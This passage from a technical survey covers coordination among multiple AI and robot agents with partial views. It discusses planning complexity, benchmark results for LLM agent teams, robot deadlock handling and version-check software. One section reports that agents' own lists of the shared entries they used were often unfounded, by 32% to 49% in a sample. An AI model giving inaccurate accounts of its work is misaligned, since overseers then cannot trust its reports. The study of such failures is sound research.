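
| Policy | Average points |
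|---|---|
| Each robot goes only if its own load is urgent | 1.0 |
| A always goes and B always waits | 1.5 |
| Both robots know both loads, and one with an urgent load goes | 1.75 |

If each robot goes when its own load is urgent, half the time the two either block each other or both wait. Without messages, each robot has four possible policies, so the pair has 16 combinations, and none of them beats the fixed rule's 1.5 points. If the robots tell each other about their loads, they gain 0.25 points per meeting over the fixed rule, so messages are worth sending only if sending them loses fewer points than that.

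### How fast the number of policies grows

Suppose an agent has two actions, two possible observations and three steps. It makes its first decision before observing anything. At the second step it needs a decision for each of two observations, and at the third step for each of four sequences of observations. That makes seven decisions with two options each, or 2⁷ = 128 policies. A fourth step adds eight more decisions, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 policies. Two such agents have about a billion (2³⁰) joint policies over four steps and almost five billion billion (2⁶²) over five.

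In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein and colleagues (2002) proved that the problem with a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. This puts it among the hardest problems in NEXP, a class that includes some problems far harder than those in NP. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most researchers believe the same is true of NP-hard problems, such as finding the best routes for a fleet of robots, but nobody has proved it. With three or more agents, the problem is NEXP-complete even if the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state.

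### What perfect communication would change

If every agent could send each observation to all the others instantly and without penalty, all the agents would have the same information. They could then run the same planning program, which would choose an action for each of them. The team's problem would become that of a single agent that receives every observation and controls every action.

This doesn't reduce the number of policies. In the four-step example, the single planner has four joint actions and four joint observations at each step. It has to make 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 decisions, so it has 4⁸⁵ policies, or about 10⁵¹. But the planner can work backwards from the last step and settle each decision separately, so it compares only 85 × 4 = 340 options. Separate agents can't do this. A's choice has to be the same whatever B has seen, so A's best choice in one situation depends on what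 B would do in several, and B's best choice depends on A in the same way. The single-agent problem can still be very hard, but nobody has proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it.

In theory, broadcast can make the team's planning problem much easier, but only if messages are free, instant and complete, and agents combine them without mistakes and follow the same plan. Real messages use tokens and arrive late, and tests on language models suggest that agents often combine them badly.

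Separating the agents' work also makes planning easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers teams whose combined observations reveal the whole state. If each agent also affects and observes only its own part of the environment, planning is NP-complete, which is still hard but much easier than without this separation. Agents with separate scopes come closer to this condition, but coding agents seldom meet it fully because a change in one file can break code in another.

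### Agents that can't combine what they collect

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent an equal share of a problem's data and let the agents decide what to tell each other. One of the easier tasks was to find the largest number in the whole data set. In the hardest group, which includes sorting all the numbers, any part of the answer may depend on any agent's data, and every agent has to submit the full answer. The researchers tested 30 tasks with teams of 2 to 100 agents, using three open-weight models from 2025. The data grew with the team, so each agent's share stayed the same size.

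The table gives GPT-OSS-120B's success rates on the hardest tasks. For comparison, a single agent received the team's combined data.

| Team size | Team | One agent with all the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 80% |
| 5 | 22% | 73% |
| 10 | 9% | 60% |
| 20 | 7% | 43% |
| 50 | 0% | 27% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, also scored 0% on these tasks with 50 and 100 agents. It still scored 41% on the easiest tasks with 100 agents.

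Part of the decline comes from the growing amount of data, since the single agent got worse too. The single-agent scores are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests 30 attempts per score. If the teams also made 30 attempts, the gap at 50 agents is clear, but the gap at 100 is only three successes and could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents collect information but fail to combine it. On the easiest tasks, for example, DeepSeek's answers were correct or nearly correct 88% of the time, but exactly correct only 62% of the time. In 29% of the runs that the researchers classified, agents had received all the data and still got the wrong answer, in one case 619 instead of 620. In 30%, they settled on different answers.

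But agents also had trouble collecting the information. The most common fault, in 37% of runs, was that agents answered before they had heard from enough of the others. One agent in a team of 100 had contacted only 28. DeepSeek's agents also sent each teammate fewer messages as teams grew, from an average of 2.8 in teams of two to 0.14 in teams of 100. Ordinary software could prevent many early answers by rejecting any that an agent gives before it has heard from everyone it needs to.

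Broadcasting everything wasn't always best. DeepSeek succeeded 40% of the time with broadcast, 39% with direct messages and 32% with shared files. GPT-OSS did better with direct messages (20%) than with broadcast (14%). On the hardest tasks, teams did worse when one agent took the lead and collected everyone's data, because that agent had too much to process.

### What partial views cost a small team

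Stronger models in smaller teams can do much better. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, had a leader and two workers divide ten jobs among themselves. Each agent knew its own resources and some of the shared ones, and they could talk for up to six rounds before the leader decided. The best possible division scored 100, and one that broke a resource limit scored 0.

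The researchers compared these teams with a single agent that had all the information and decided in one round, and with teams that had all the information and discussed it. The table gives average scores over 60 tasks, without mathematical tools.

| Model | Team with partial views | One agent with full view | Team with full view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
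| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

Teams with partial views scored 5 to 34 points lower than teams that saw everything. Discussion seems to have helped, since teams with a full view scored 4 to 21 points higher than a single agent with the same information. For GLM-4.7, the two effects roughly cancelled out. The gain over a single agent may come simply from having several rounds to find mistakes, in which case a single agent that checked its own work might improve as much. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the scores probably understate what they can do.

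The form of the information mattered too. On a menu-planning task where all the information was numerical, two GPT-5.1 agents who each had part of it scored 95.6, close to the 96.7 scored by a single agent who had all of it. When the guests' preferences were described in text instead, the pair scored 56.0 and the single agent 90.7. Numbers are easy to pass on exactly, while a summary of a guest's preferences may leave out a detail the other agent needs.

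### When good individual messages don't add up

In *CRAFT*, Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026) tested agents on a task in which three directors each see one side of a structure made of coloured blocks and tell a fourth agent, the builder, how to build it. The builder sees only the unfinished structure and the directors' messages, and makes one move per turn.

The researchers compared seven proprietary models with eight open-weight ones as directors. The proprietary models scored higher on private reasoning (0.83 against 0.66) and on the quality of each message (0.64 against 0.50), but their teams made less progress in 20 turns (0.39 against 0.53, where 1 is a finished structure). Many of these directors kept asking the builder to remove blocks, each correcting what looked wrong from its own side. These "correction spirals" used up turns without advancing the structure, as in a livelock.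 With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the directors, 54% of moves were removals, though only about 7% of moves needed to be.

This is weak evidence that better communicators make worse teams. If each model counts as one observation, a difference in progress this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The best team used a proprietary model, Gemini 3 Flash. The builder also had a list of moves that were sure to help, which may have favoured directors whose messages rarely led it to choose other moves.

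Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, also found that an agent's individual skill may not match its ability to coordinate. Their agents played a survival game in which each saw only its surroundings and could broadcast messages. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available reward for ordinary progress but only 4.2% for coordinated tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% and 17.5%, respectively. Communication contributed more to coordination than memory or reasoning did.

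### Robots that see a small square of floor

A robot with a limited view may not see the cause of a jam, but it can tell that it isn't getting anywhere. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PC2P*, use this to break deadlocks locally. Each of their simulated robots sees a 9-by-9 square of cells, and a neural network chooses its moves. It exchanges messages only with visible robots whose presence would change its next move. When robots get stuck, the method works as follows:

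1. Compare the robot's last four positions. If it hasn't reached its goal, it counts as stuck if the first position equals the third and the second equals the fourth. It is then either standing still or moving back and forth between two cells.
2. Group it with its neighbours if each of them is also stuck or has already reached its goal.
3. Draw a small map around the group. If a robot's goal is outside the map, give it a temporary goal inside.
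4. Have a conventional planner find joint moves for the group, then return control to the neural network.

The planner sees the whole of the small map, so for a few steps the group's problem becomes a single-agent one. In crowded simulations, this raised the success rate from 67% to 77% with 256 robots and from 42% to 56% with 512. Information about local crowding helped even more. Without it, success fell to 50% with 256 robots and 18% with 512, so the robots avoided many jams by anticipating them.

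Comparing four positions misses longer loops. In the earlier corridor livelock, robot A moves through cells 1, 2, 3 and 2 before returning to 1, and no four positions in a row meet the condition. A longer record would catch this loop. Li and colleagues also compared their method only with other learned planners, so the results don't show how it compares with a right-of-way rule such as PIBT. In principle, PIBT doesn't need a view of the whole floor either. Two robots can compete for the same cell only if they are within two moves of each other, although a chain of pushes may extend much farther.

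### Agents that don't know about each other

An agent that doesn't know about another agent has no reason to negotiate with it or look for its messages. Coding agents that were unaware of each other seldom produced changes that worked together. Locks and version checks still work because the software that controls the resource applies them to every agent. A fixed order for acquiring resources also works, as long as whoever launches the agents gives them all the same order.

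Dividing the work in advance requires someone who knows about all the agents. If two developers independently start agents on the same project, there may be no such person. A shared coordinator can fill that role, but only if every agent must register with it before making changes.

### A coordinator that doesn't know what agents have read

Version checks and notifications depend on a record of what each agent has read. *S-Bus* describes software that builds this record by logging the version of every shared entry an agent fetches, so a version check can cover all those entries.

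Agents often rely on entries they fetched much earlier. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, agents referred to shared entries 128,622 times, and the software did not observe 73.9% of those references as reads. That share ranged from 51% to 84% across ten kinds of coding task.

These figures are hard to interpret because the paper defines a hidden read in two ways. One covers any entry that the agent didn't fetch in the same step, while the other covers only entries that it hadn't fetched at any point in the session. The same-step definition fits better with the paper's finding that a log of the whole session contained 99.8% of the entries agents said they had used. If an agent reads an entry at step 5 and uses it from memory at step 12, the log still has the version from step 5, so a version check can detect whether the entry has changed. The log would miss information that reached the agent another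 way, such as in another agent's message.

The agents' own reports were less reliable. In a separate test, agents listed the entries they had used at each step. A language model judged 32% of the claimed uses in a sample to be unfounded, and a human judged 49% unfounded. *S-Bus* concludes that the log covers less than 70% of the entries agents really used, but this doesn't follow. If the log contains 99.8% of the entries the agents listed, it misses at most 0.2% of them, however many of the claimed uses are unfounded. Coverage could be lower if agents used entries they didn't report, but the rate of false claims doesn't measure such omissions.

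False claims in agents' own lists would make a version check based on those lists reject work because of changes to entries that played no part in it. A check based on a log of real reads can also cause many rejections. In another test, four agents designed a data pipeline, each writing one component and reading all four. With the check off, 590 of 639 saves (92%) relied on at least one outdated reading. With it on, none of 638 did, but each run of about 16 saves had around 15 rejections, so a save took almost two attempts on average. The test didn't measure how many of the outdated readings would have harmed the design.

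The software could also infer from an agent's text which entries it used. Searching for the entries' names found only 7% of the uses that agents reported. A second language model found between 59% and 77%, but this adds another model call. CoAgent does not need to infer this because its tools declare what they read.

### Which remedies still work

The table shows how each gap affects the remedies.

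| Remedy | Agents see only part of the environment | Agents don't know of each other | Coordinator doesn't know what agents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conventions | Work if agents can identify the resource | Work if every agent has the same rule | Work |
| Right of way | Works if nearby robots can communicate | Fails | Not affected |
| Locks | Work | Work | Protect writes, but may miss outdated readings |
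| Version checks | Work | Work | Miss changes to unrecorded reads |
| Advance division of work | Works if the planner knows the scopes | Works if the planner knows all the agents | Keeps writes apart, but code may still break |
| Broadcast | Helps if agents can combine the messages | Fails unless software delivers the messages | Works, since everyone gets every message |
| Notifications | Work | Work if software sends them | Miss agents that need the news |
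| Negotiation | Works if agents know what to ask | Fails | Depends on agents telling each other |
| Repair after a clash | Needs someone who sees the combined result | Same | Tests may find the damage |

Scopes cause trouble for advance planning in the same way that reads do for version checks, because declared scopes often turn out too narrow.

Locks and version checks still work well when agents see only part of the shared state, because the resource records who is using it or which version is current. But they don't help an agent discover relevant files. An agent that never opens the file defining a price in cents can pass every version check and still write code that expects dollars.

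Fixed conventions require the least observation, but they ignore useful information that agents have. In the passage example, A goes first even in the quarter of meetings where only B's load is urgent.
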